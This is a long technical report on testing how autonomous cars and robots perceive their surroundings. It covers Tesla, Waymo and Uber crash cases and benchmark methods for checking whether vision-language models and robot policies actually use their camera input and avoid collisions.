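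NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Deployers need different tests for these two failures, but NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved each.

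Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage of its inquiry, it also noted Tesla's April 2025 claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated detector, and in July it was still asking for the tests behind the photon-counting claim.

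FSD requires a supervising driver, who is supposed to catch what the cameras miss. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency wants Tesla to account for several public statements, including a company post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to take over in those conditions.

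The count of nine is incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Investigators are also analysing six more incidents that may be related. To calculate a crash rate, they would need the miles driven with FSD, preferably in poor visibility, and they requested monthly mileage in each driving mode in the July letter. The letter also defines a relevant crash broadly, as one in which FSD was active at any time from 15 seconds before the collision, so a driver could have switched the system off well before impact.

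Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three further deaths from federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked by cones and flares in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed this or established that any limit of the cameras caused the crash. The crash should not be counted as a perception failure until investigators know from the car's logs what the software was doing.

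### Driving into water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mph speed limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes this in its defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that it happened in San Antonio during extreme weather and that nobody was injured. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

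The sensors evidently worked, and the software detected the floodwater, so the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it reported the hazard. The error occurred somewhere between that report and the decision to continue, and Waymo's account is consistent with two explanations.

The car may have misjudged how deep the water was. A camera image shows the water's surface and extent but little about its depth. A car should slow down for shallow water and stop for deep water, so one that mistook deep water for shallow water would behave as this one did. That would be a recognition error, even though the label "flooded" was correct.

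Or the car may have estimated the danger reasonably and then weighed it badly. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, L the harm from entering impassable water, and c the harm from stopping in the road. The expected harm is p·L if the car continues and c if it stops, so a planner that minimises expected harm stops only when

p > c/L

The harm of stopping, c, is larger on a fast road because another driver may run into the stationary car. If stopping on a slow road is a tenth as harmful as entering impassable water, the planner stops there once p exceeds 0.1. If stopping on a fast road is three tenths as harmful, the planner continues at p = 0.2. This could explain why Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", but the company has not published how its planner makes this choice. Overestimating c or underestimating L would also make the planner continue when it should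 stop, even with perfect perception.

Waymo left the cause blank on the recall form. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall also gives no cause, stating only that the software may allow the car to slow and then drive into standing water. The cause is also unclear in a later recall, which concerned Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone.

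On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company also promised additional safeguards in a statement reported by The Next Web (2026). The restriction makes encounters with floodwater rarer but does not correct the car's judgement of water, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

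A flood resembles the rare scenes for which Waymo says it uses a VLM. The model would help only if its answer reached the planner in time and sufficiently influenced the planner's decision, so an engineer reviewing such an event would want to see both the answer and the planner's response.

### Losing sight of a police officer

A car can also respond correctly to what it detects and then abandon the response. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which retells Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and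 collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site with a mocking tone, but a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, supports its central point. Waymo told Reuters that the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

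Sensing and recognition both worked at first, since the car stopped when told to. AutoSpies interprets what followed as the car having "forgotten" the order. The software may have dropped the command once the officer disappeared from view. Or it may have kept the command but wrongly treated it as expired, which would be a fault in the decision. The car's behaviour doesn't show which happened. Cars covered by NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also stopped, in their case for school buses, and then moved off too early. In that report, Waymo mentions features meant to avoid holding up buses.

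An order may still apply when the latest camera frame contains no trace of it, so the software needs memory. The formula for a policy given earlier, π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l), includes every observation since the start, but many networks receive only the last few frames. For example, two cars could be at identical intersections, each with a lorry blocking the view ahead. An officer has told one car to wait, while nobody is directing traffic at the other intersection. Once the frames showing the order have dropped out of the input, the network receives the same input in both cars and computes the same action. Better recognition would not help, because the remaining frames contain no evidence of the order, so the software has to store it in some form.

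It also has to distinguish an empty spot from a hidden one. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to the officer still being there, and its detector finds a visible officer in 90% of frames. If the spot is in full view and a frame shows nobody, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.66

If the detector finds nobody in a second frame, the probability that the officer is still there falls to 16%, assuming the detector's errors in the two frames are independent. But if a lorry blocks the view, the detector will find nobody whether the officer is there or not, so the probability should stay at 95%. Software that treats blocked frames like clear ones will register the officer as gone within a fraction of a second.

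When a road user is hidden, tracking software can extrapolate their position. It moves the object along at its last known velocity, widens the area where the object might be, and deletes it after some time without a new detection. The car plans as if nobody were there if the software deletes the object too early, and brakes for people who have already left if it deletes the object too late.

Commands need a different rule, because an order to stop does not weaken with time. It applies until the officer waves the car on or until clearly nobody is directing traffic any more. An engineer could store the order as a separate state that only those two events can cancel. The car would also need a way to ask a remote human for help, or it might wait at the line long after the police had left.

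In the May collision, the officer's order to stop may have been the car's only protection. If the obstruction had hidden the other vehicle from the start, that vehicle would not have appeared in any stored frames. An officer standing elsewhere in the intersection could have seen it clearly, and the signal to stop would have reflected that view. A controller that drops a human instruction can therefore lose information that its own sensors never captured.

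A crash report from Austin, Texas, may describe the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) reproduces Waymo's submission to NHTSA about a collision in May 2026, with the day blacked out. A driverless Waymo car stopped at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic, then drove in "after cross traffic cleared". A passenger car entered from its right at an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield but was still travelling at 8 mph when the two collided. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

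The Austin narrative matches the recall on the month, the police, the stop, the cross-traffic and the collision. But it does not mention an officer signaling to the Waymo car, a blocked view or a large obstruction, and the published accounts of the recall do not name a city. The two probably describe the same collision, but this is unconfirmed. If they do, anyone who read only the crash report would probably have classified it as a failure to yield and not looked for a memory fault.

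Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to Reuters. The recall, filed on 19 November, appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These vehicles shared the software, but the public accounts describe only one collision.

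### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing class

The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a far more detailed reconstruction of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, than exists for any of the cases above. The vehicle that hit her used an earlier generation of software.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road at about 45 mph (20.1 m/s), with a human operator behind the wheel. It carried lidar, radar and cameras. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking an object there until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Uber's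 design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels did more damage than any single wrong one. To predict where an object is going, software needs its velocity, which it can estimate from the change in position between observations:

v ≈ (x₂ − x₁)/Δt

Whenever the label changed, Uber's system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It then treated the newly labelled object as stationary, or assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her earlier positions could have corrected the recognition error, but without them the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

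The car had enough time to stop. Assuming a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 45 mph needs 39 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 s at its original speed. A correct prediction at any point in the first 3.7 s after detection would therefore have been early enough. Measuring only the share of frames with a detection would have missed the problem, and even the label "bicycle" was partly correct because the woman was pushing one. To find the problem, a tester would have had to check whether the object kept the same identity and a plausible velocity from frame to frame.

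The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking, Uber had built in a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the system held off braking while it checked the hazard or until the operator took over. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could no longer avoid the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

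The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the misclassification. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on those operators to catch this kind of software error.

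## Testing whether a vision-language model uses what it sees

The NTSB could compare the labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg with what was on the road. A VLM's answers are harder to check, because a model that makes little use of the image can still be right. It can answer "yes" to "Should the driver slow down at this crossing?" simply because texts about crossings usually recommend slowing down, and an ordinary benchmark counts that answer as correct.

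Testers therefore change the input and record whether the answer changes with it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) expresses the simplest comparison in symbols. For an image x and a question q, the tester collects two responses from the model M:

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

The second run has no image. If the model describes visual details in both runs, its first response may also have come from learned language patterns, which the first response alone could not have shown. The table gives a fuller procedure.

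| Step | What a well-grounded model does | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Declines to answer, or does no better than guessing | The wording of the question gives away the answer |
| Change one thing in the scene | Changes its answer only if the change matters | The edit alters other things or leaves traces |
| Negate the question | Reverses its answer | A failure may lie in the language, not the vision |
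| Ask for positions | Gives the right side and distance | The scoring accepts large errors |
| Degrade the image | Becomes less accurate and less confident | The damage misses the part of the image that matters |
| Compare confidence with accuracy | Is right in 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence | A good average hides which answers are wrong |

The tester has to keep the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings the same throughout, or a changed answer may have another cause.

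### Removing the image

In January 2025, Xie, Kong and colleagues introduced DriveBench, one of the first benchmarks to apply this test to driving, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The researchers tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and completely black frames.

Some questions asked how an object in the scene was moving and offered three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. People who answered a sample of the questions with clean images scored 93.3%, so the images evidently contained most of the answers. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% with black frames instead. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests a set of about 200 questions and a difference of one answer.

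The questions helped the models guess. They named the camera and the object's coordinates in the frame, which give some indication of where the object is heading. The answers in the source dataset were also unbalanced, with "going straight" correct for about 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers, but the clues in the wording remained.

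A large drop in accuracy when images are removed can be a good sign. Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without images, while the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B lost only 2.5 points. The 72B model's score was well below the guessing rate, so it may have favoured a wrong option or declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a black frame, but the scoring would count it as an error, so a tester should count refusals separately.

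The newest test of this kind is *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026). The researchers asked six small open models 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 road images, using rules to derive the correct answers from existing annotations. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training for the task. Given a blank image, they often gave confident driving advice and refused only inconsistently. When asked to explain wrong answers, the models tended to cite general safety rules or details absent from the scene, such as a wet road.

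### What an average score hides

Two of the six models, PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B, each answered 66.7% of the adverse-weather questions correctly but made very different errors. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published rates, which imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 45% of the questions.

| | PaliGemma 3B | SmolVLM 2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% |
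| Correct when "yes" is right | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Correct when "no" is right | 65.8% | 85.8% |
| Wrong "no" answers per 1,000 questions | 147 | 256 |
| Wrong "yes" answers per 1,000 questions | 186 | 77 |
| Overall accuracy if "yes" were right in only 10% of cases | 66% | 82% |

PaliGemma missed about 32% of the "yes" cases and SmolVLM about 56%. These rates don't measure how often the models overlooked hazards, because some questions ask about the lighting or the state of the road, and a wrong "no" to a question about whether it is safe to overtake would only make a car more cautious. A tester should sort the questions by what a wrong answer would cause before quoting a miss rate.

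The last row matters for deployment because hazards are rare on most roads. The rarer they are, the more a model can raise its overall accuracy by answering "no". SmolVLM would then have much higher accuracy than PaliGemma while still missing more hazards, and a program that always answered "no" would score 90%.

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception, separates a model's tendency to say "yes" from its ability to distinguish the two kinds of case:

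d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of "yes" cases that the model answers correctly, F is the share of "no" cases in which it answers "yes", and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and an unbiased model with a d′ of 3 is right about 93% of the time. PaliGemma's d′ is 0.87 and SmolVLM's is 0.92, so they are about equally bad at telling "yes" cases from "no" cases and differ mainly in how much evidence they need before answering "yes". As with Tesla's visibility detector, moving the threshold for "yes" would only reduce misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse, whereas better use of the image could reduce both.

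Gangisetty and colleagues measure the bias as accuracy on "yes" cases minus accuracy on "no" cases. The bias varies with the subject of the question as well as the model. SmolVLM's was −42.0 points for weather and −3.2 for junctions, while InternVL3 8B's was +18.4 for weather and −2.5 for junctions. A threshold tuned on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another. On a third set of questions, about the positions and likely movements of nearby road users, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had the best overall accuracy, 78.8%, but answered only 51.3% of the "yes" cases correctly.

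All six models scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, although less is visible at night. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to questions for which "yes" is usually the right answer at night, such as whether to use headlights. Moondream 2B, which had a strong bias towards answering "yes", scored 80.2% on night scenes and 36.6% on clear daytime ones.

### Changing the scene or the question

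Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear scenes and counted how often each model's answer differed between the clear and altered versions. Moondream changed its answer in 13.4% of these pairs and PaliGemma in 39.3%, the highest rate. The researchers regard these rates as low, but fog does not change the right answer to every question, and the published rates do not separate necessary changes from unnecessary ones. LLaVA-OV 8B changed fewer answers (32.6%) than PaliGemma but was much more accurate overall. Testers learn more from pairs in which the correct answer is known to reverse.

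Erasing a single object makes the expected change clearer. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. They identified the object each model had named as its reason for acting, erased it from every camera view, and ran the model again. They also removed shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left signs of the object, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. In the remaining cases, none of the models still cited the erased object. This is good evidence that what the models wrote about the scene depended on the images, although the test covers only objects they had already mentioned.

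Negating a question tests how well a model handles language. A model that ignores the word "not" gives the same answer to "Should the driver stop?" and "Should the driver not stop?", so if it gets the original right, it gets the negated version wrong. Moondream answered 60.1% of the original weather questions correctly, so ignoring "not" would give it about 40% on the negated ones, close to its actual score of 36.6%. LLaVA-OV would have fallen from 78.3% to about 22%, but it scored 44.2%, so it must have taken the negation into account in some cases. Only Qwen2.5-VL 7B did well on the negated questions, with 73.4%.

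When the researchers rephrased the weather questions without changing their meaning, the models gave consistent answers 78.5% to 87.1% of the time, so these errors do not come from a general problem with wording. A robot that takes instructions in words but handles "not" poorly is hazardous even if its vision is perfect, because it could respond to "do not reach while her hand is on the table" by reaching while her hand is there.

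### Asking for positions

A correct description of a scene can still leave out the information a planner needs most, such as the distances used in the separation formula for robots and the stopping formula for cars. In Gangisetty and colleagues' tests, the models correctly answered 48.2% to 75.4% of the questions about whether something was to the left, to the right or ahead. No model exceeded 62.3% on questions about what the car should do given those positions.

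Estimating positions numerically is harder still. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models in October 2026. Three were general-purpose models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two were made for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B, a VLM, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a VLA that can also answer questions). One of the study's four question sets, STRIDE-QA Bench, counts an answer as correct if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading is within 10 degrees. On clean images, Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at 18.1%, while the two driving models scored 8.9% and 9.5%.

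An answer that passes that test may still be too inaccurate for braking. For a pedestrian 20 m away, the test accepts any estimate from 15 m to 25 m. The car in the earlier calculation needs 20.7 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it would have enough room if the pedestrian were 25 m away, but not at 20 m. Testers should base the tolerance on the stopping distance at the intended speed.

### Degrading the image and comparing confidence with accuracy

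Glare and fog preceded several of the Tesla crashes described earlier, so a tester also needs to know how a VLM's answers change in poor visibility. In DriveBench, people's scores on questions about the car's next manoeuvre fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when Xie and colleagues degraded the images. GPT-4o's score, which another language model assigned, fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. The small drop could mean that GPT-4o is robust to poor images or that it makes little use of images at all, and the no-image test is needed to tell which.

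When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points for fog and 13 for darkness. Some models replied that the image did not allow an answer. They could detect the damage, but seldom mentioned it unless the question did. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, often identified the type of bad weather correctly when asked, but still answered "going ahead" to questions about movement whatever the image showed. Deployers therefore can't rely on a VLM to report, without being asked, that its camera is no longer usable.

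A model can also attach a probability to each answer, which engineers call its confidence. Mammen and colleagues checked whether this remained informative under four kinds of artificial damage: glare, fog, motion blur and patches that blur part of the lens. They used three measures. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

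ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. For this ranking, the researchers used a separate uncertainty score that takes into account how much the answer depended on important parts of the image.

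The damage most clearly affected answers to questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were. With clean images, Qwen3.5-9B answered 42.1% correctly with a calibration error of 49.5 points. Under glare, its accuracy fell to 29.5% and the error rose to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers used to calculate the calibration error, its average confidence was its accuracy plus that error, or about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. In that case, it lost nearly a third of its correct answers while its average confidence did not fall, so an alarm based on average confidence would not have gone off. Its Brier score was 0.475 with clean images, already much worse than if it had always answered "50%", and 0.60 with glare.

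Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy rose slightly, from 35.3% to 36.4%, and its calibration error fell from 23.8 to 22.0 points. But its AUROC dropped from 61.6% to 54.9%, meaning its uncertainty score became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, which a system needs to do when deciding whether to disregard the model.

On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy changed by less than three points for every model. Many of these questions depend partly on the rules of the road, which fog does not obscure, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would cope with fog on the road.

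Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that emphasises the parts of the image that the model weights most. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by 7.4 points with clean images, but made its confidence less reliable. The method usually took less than a second, but it took about three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on the distance questions, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 42 m.

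### Collision grounding

A VLM that monitors a robot for collisions has to judge whether the robot's body is touching something or about to touch it. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) calls this ability collision grounding. It requires the model to combine the images with the robot's size and shape, the camera's position on the robot, and how the distance between the robot and nearby objects or people is changing. A description such as "A person is standing near the robot" may be accurate without establishing whether the two are touching or about to touch.

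The TouchSafeBench benchmark contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot modelled on Boston Dynamics' Spot shares a home with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct labels do not depend on human judgement. Each of two tasks has 450 clips, divided equally among three answers, and each clip shows three moments. In one task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, touching an object or wall, or touching the person. In the other, it warns of a contact that has not yet happened. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the person is less than 1.5 m away but no contact follows within the warning period.

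Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an earlier version of the robot planner described at the start. They report macro-F1, which is the average over the three answers of

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the model's alarms of that type that were correct, and R is the share of real events of that type that it caught. The best result for current contact was 56.2%, by GPT-5.5 with all the cameras, and the best for early warning was 51.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert who answered a sample of the same clips scored 74.1% and 75.3% with all the cameras. He or she was one person, and always worked with the robot's and the person's own views before seeing the rest, so practice may account for part of the score.

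The models had most trouble with furniture and walls. On average, they identified 21.5% of the clips in which the robot was touching an object or wall, compared with 39% of those in which it was touching the person. When contact with an object or wall was imminent, about half of their errors were warnings about the person instead. The cameras were part of the problem. With only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert's F1 for contact with objects was 34.2%, about the same as GPT-5.5's. No camera covered the whole robot, and light touches left no visible trace.

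False alarms were common too. With the same two views, GPT-5.5 gave an alarm on 77.3% of the near misses, the expert on 46.9%, and Gemini Robotics-ER on 34.0%. When the researchers gave Gemini Robotics-ER an overhead map of the room and the movements, its false-alarm rate fell to 6.0%, but mostly because it rarely warned of imminent contact with objects, for which its F1 was only 8.5%. Adding depth images, which record the distance from the camera to each point, did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues explain that the model would still have to relate these distances to the outline of the robot's body, which was given only as a description in the prompt.

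A correct warning may still come too late for the robot to stop. The clips of imminent contact with a person end between 0.17 and 0.67 s before the contact. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.5 s to stop, plus the time the VLM takes to answer.

Wang and colleagues then used real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether the robot was safe or within a metre of someone, and was right in 52.0% of clips, which is close to chance. Its answers nearly always agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (r = 0.24). Simulated graphics therefore can't fully explain the errors. However, the recordings contain no collisions, and the camera was on a person's head, not the robot.

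### Larger models and models tuned for driving

Many of the weakest scores above come from open models with 2 to 10 billion parameters. These models answered questions instead of steering, and most had no training for driving. None of these studies tested Waymo's driving VLM, which is only one part of the company's design. These results don't justify applying a 56% miss rate to a Waymo car or to any other model on the road. A developer can still run every step of the test procedure on a private model, and studies of larger and specialised models give some idea of which weaknesses to look for.

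Size alone does not stop a model from answering without an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that frontier models gave detailed descriptions of images nobody had supplied and scored highly on general and medical benchmarks without any pictures. Their scores fell markedly when the prompt told them to guess because there was no image. A tester should therefore run the no-image step with a prompt that implies an image is present, as it would when a camera fails during use.

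A driving test gives more favourable evidence for the strongest model. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four frontier models command the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while the model computed, so slow answers could affect the driving. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each, and none got past the halfway point. Astra could hardly have finished without using the camera frames, although it also had the record of its first attempt. Completing one low-speed course around cones is little evidence of how it would respond to a child stepping out from behind a van.

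Studies have reached different conclusions about how much models tuned for driving rely on images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) calls the planning of one such model "effectively visually inert", because adding noise to the images, replacing them with contradictory scenes or removing them made little difference to its plans. In a simulated example from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), another driving model slowed down for a stationary car when it had camera images but drove on without them. It still slowed down when the researchers randomly discarded 75% of the image data. Tuning a model for driving doesn't guarantee that it uses what it sees, so each model needs its own test.

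A model can also describe a hazard correctly and drive into it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier that read the model's internal representation of the images could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths passed through the obstacle. The car's recent speed mattered most. In tests on recorded drives, withholding the speed history changed how far ahead the model planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

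The written reasoning was no better as a guide to the path. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning described a move to the left or right, the model's path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases. The mismatch is not inevitable, since the path of AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, gave a decision to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not the obstacle was there, although it often described the stopped vehicle. Good answers about the scene are therefore not enough evidence to approve a model that also controls the car.

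Cercola and colleagues then tested whether Alpamayo-1.5 could brake for an obstacle at all. In 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a crash, the model slowed down but still hit the car 13 times. Without retraining the model, they supplied the car's exact position and adjusted each path as the model generated it, to penalise driving past a safe stopping point. With this adjustment, the model stopped in time in all 24 scenes.

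## Testing how robot policies hit people and objects

Alpamayo-1.5 showed that a policy's movements need testing as well as its answers. Engineers run the policy many times, in a simulator or on real hardware, and record what happens. Most published tests report a success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. This measure can miss collisions, since a robot that fetches a mug on every run can have a success rate of 100% even if it knocks over a glass each time.

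*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a simulated arm has to reach a goal without hitting pillars. The simulator lets a run continue after a collision, and the arm can pass through a pillar to reach the goal. The success rate therefore stays close to 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of its runs.

### Counting collisions as well as successes

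Let S mean that the robot completed its task and C that it hit something during the run. Three rates describe the outcome better than success alone:

- The collision rate, P(C), is the share of all runs that include a collision.
- The dirty-success rate, P(C | S), is the share of successful runs that include one.
- The safe success rate, P(S)·(1 − P(C | S)), is the share of all runs in which the robot completed the task and hit nothing.

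A tester should report both the collision rate and the safe success rate. The collision rate means little by itself, because a robot that never moves has a rate of zero. The safe success rate doesn't show whether the other runs ended in a harmless timeout or with a broken glass.

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six navigation policies that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. On 1,839 routes, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each policy's successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. OmniNav, a VLA, had the highest success rate, 67.5%, but also the highest share of successes with contact, 56.8%. Its safe success rate, which counts only successful runs without contact, works out at 29.2%, the fourth best of the six. ETP-R1, which plans on a map of connected places, had the best, 37.7%. The first contact typically came between a third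 and halfway through the run.

Collision rates from different papers may not be comparable. Li and colleagues define a safety violation rate per run, while *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), a study of drones, counts the share of steps in which a collision occurs. For example, ETP-R1 made contact in 4.0% of its steps on average, but 41.7% of its successful runs included contact. Pham and colleagues also count collision events, so a robot that pushes against the same wall for 20 steps in a row has 20 collision steps but one event.

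Test results also depend on the simulator's settings. Many navigation tests let a robot slide along a wall after touching it, which a real robot may not be able to do. When Pham and colleagues made the wall stop the robot, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav's fell to 31.4%. Some test software detects a collision only when the robot fails to move. With sliding allowed, that method classified 77.7% to 87.6% of the runs with contact as collision-free.

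Pham and colleagues' simulator registers contact whenever an obstacle shortens a step. It does not measure force, so brushing against a sofa counts the same as driving into it. No people move through the simulated homes. The contact rates therefore show how often the policies touched objects and are not injury rates.

A tester can also record near-contacts, runs in which the robot comes within a chosen distance of a person or object without touching it. For people, a sensible threshold is the protective separation distance at the robot's current speed. Near-contacts are usually more common than collisions, so a tester can find a problem in fewer runs by counting them. The distances should come from the simulator or from separate sensors, because a policy that fails to detect a hand cannot measure how close the robot came to it.

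### LIBERO-Safety

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading VLAs now score close to the maximum. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports a score of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open model OpenVLA that produces actions faster. The LIBERO tasks include little that the robot must avoid. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) added obstacles, hands and people.

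The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups. Four groups involve movement: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a simulated person, reaching around obstacles on a table, and reaching around a human hand that holds an object in the air. The fifth group tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions, and the researchers tested a separate set of models on it.

Each group has three levels, L0 to L2, with five tasks at each level. In the two avoidance groups, the obstacle stands still at L0 and moves along a line or a circle at L1. At L2, the robot faces obstacles or hand poses that were absent from its fine-tuning data. When the robot works with a person, L1 instead changes the positions of the person and the objects, and L2 rewords the instruction.

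Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from L0 and L1 only. They ran each policy ten times per task with each of three training seeds, which gives 150 runs per level. A run ends in failure as soon as the robot touches a forbidden object or its gripper presses too hard on a protected one, such as a hand. The benchmark's success rate is therefore a safe success rate. The table gives this rate in per cent for the two avoidance groups.

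| Policy | Table: fixed obstacle | Table: moving | Table: unfamiliar | Hand: still | Hand: moving | Hand: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13.3 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
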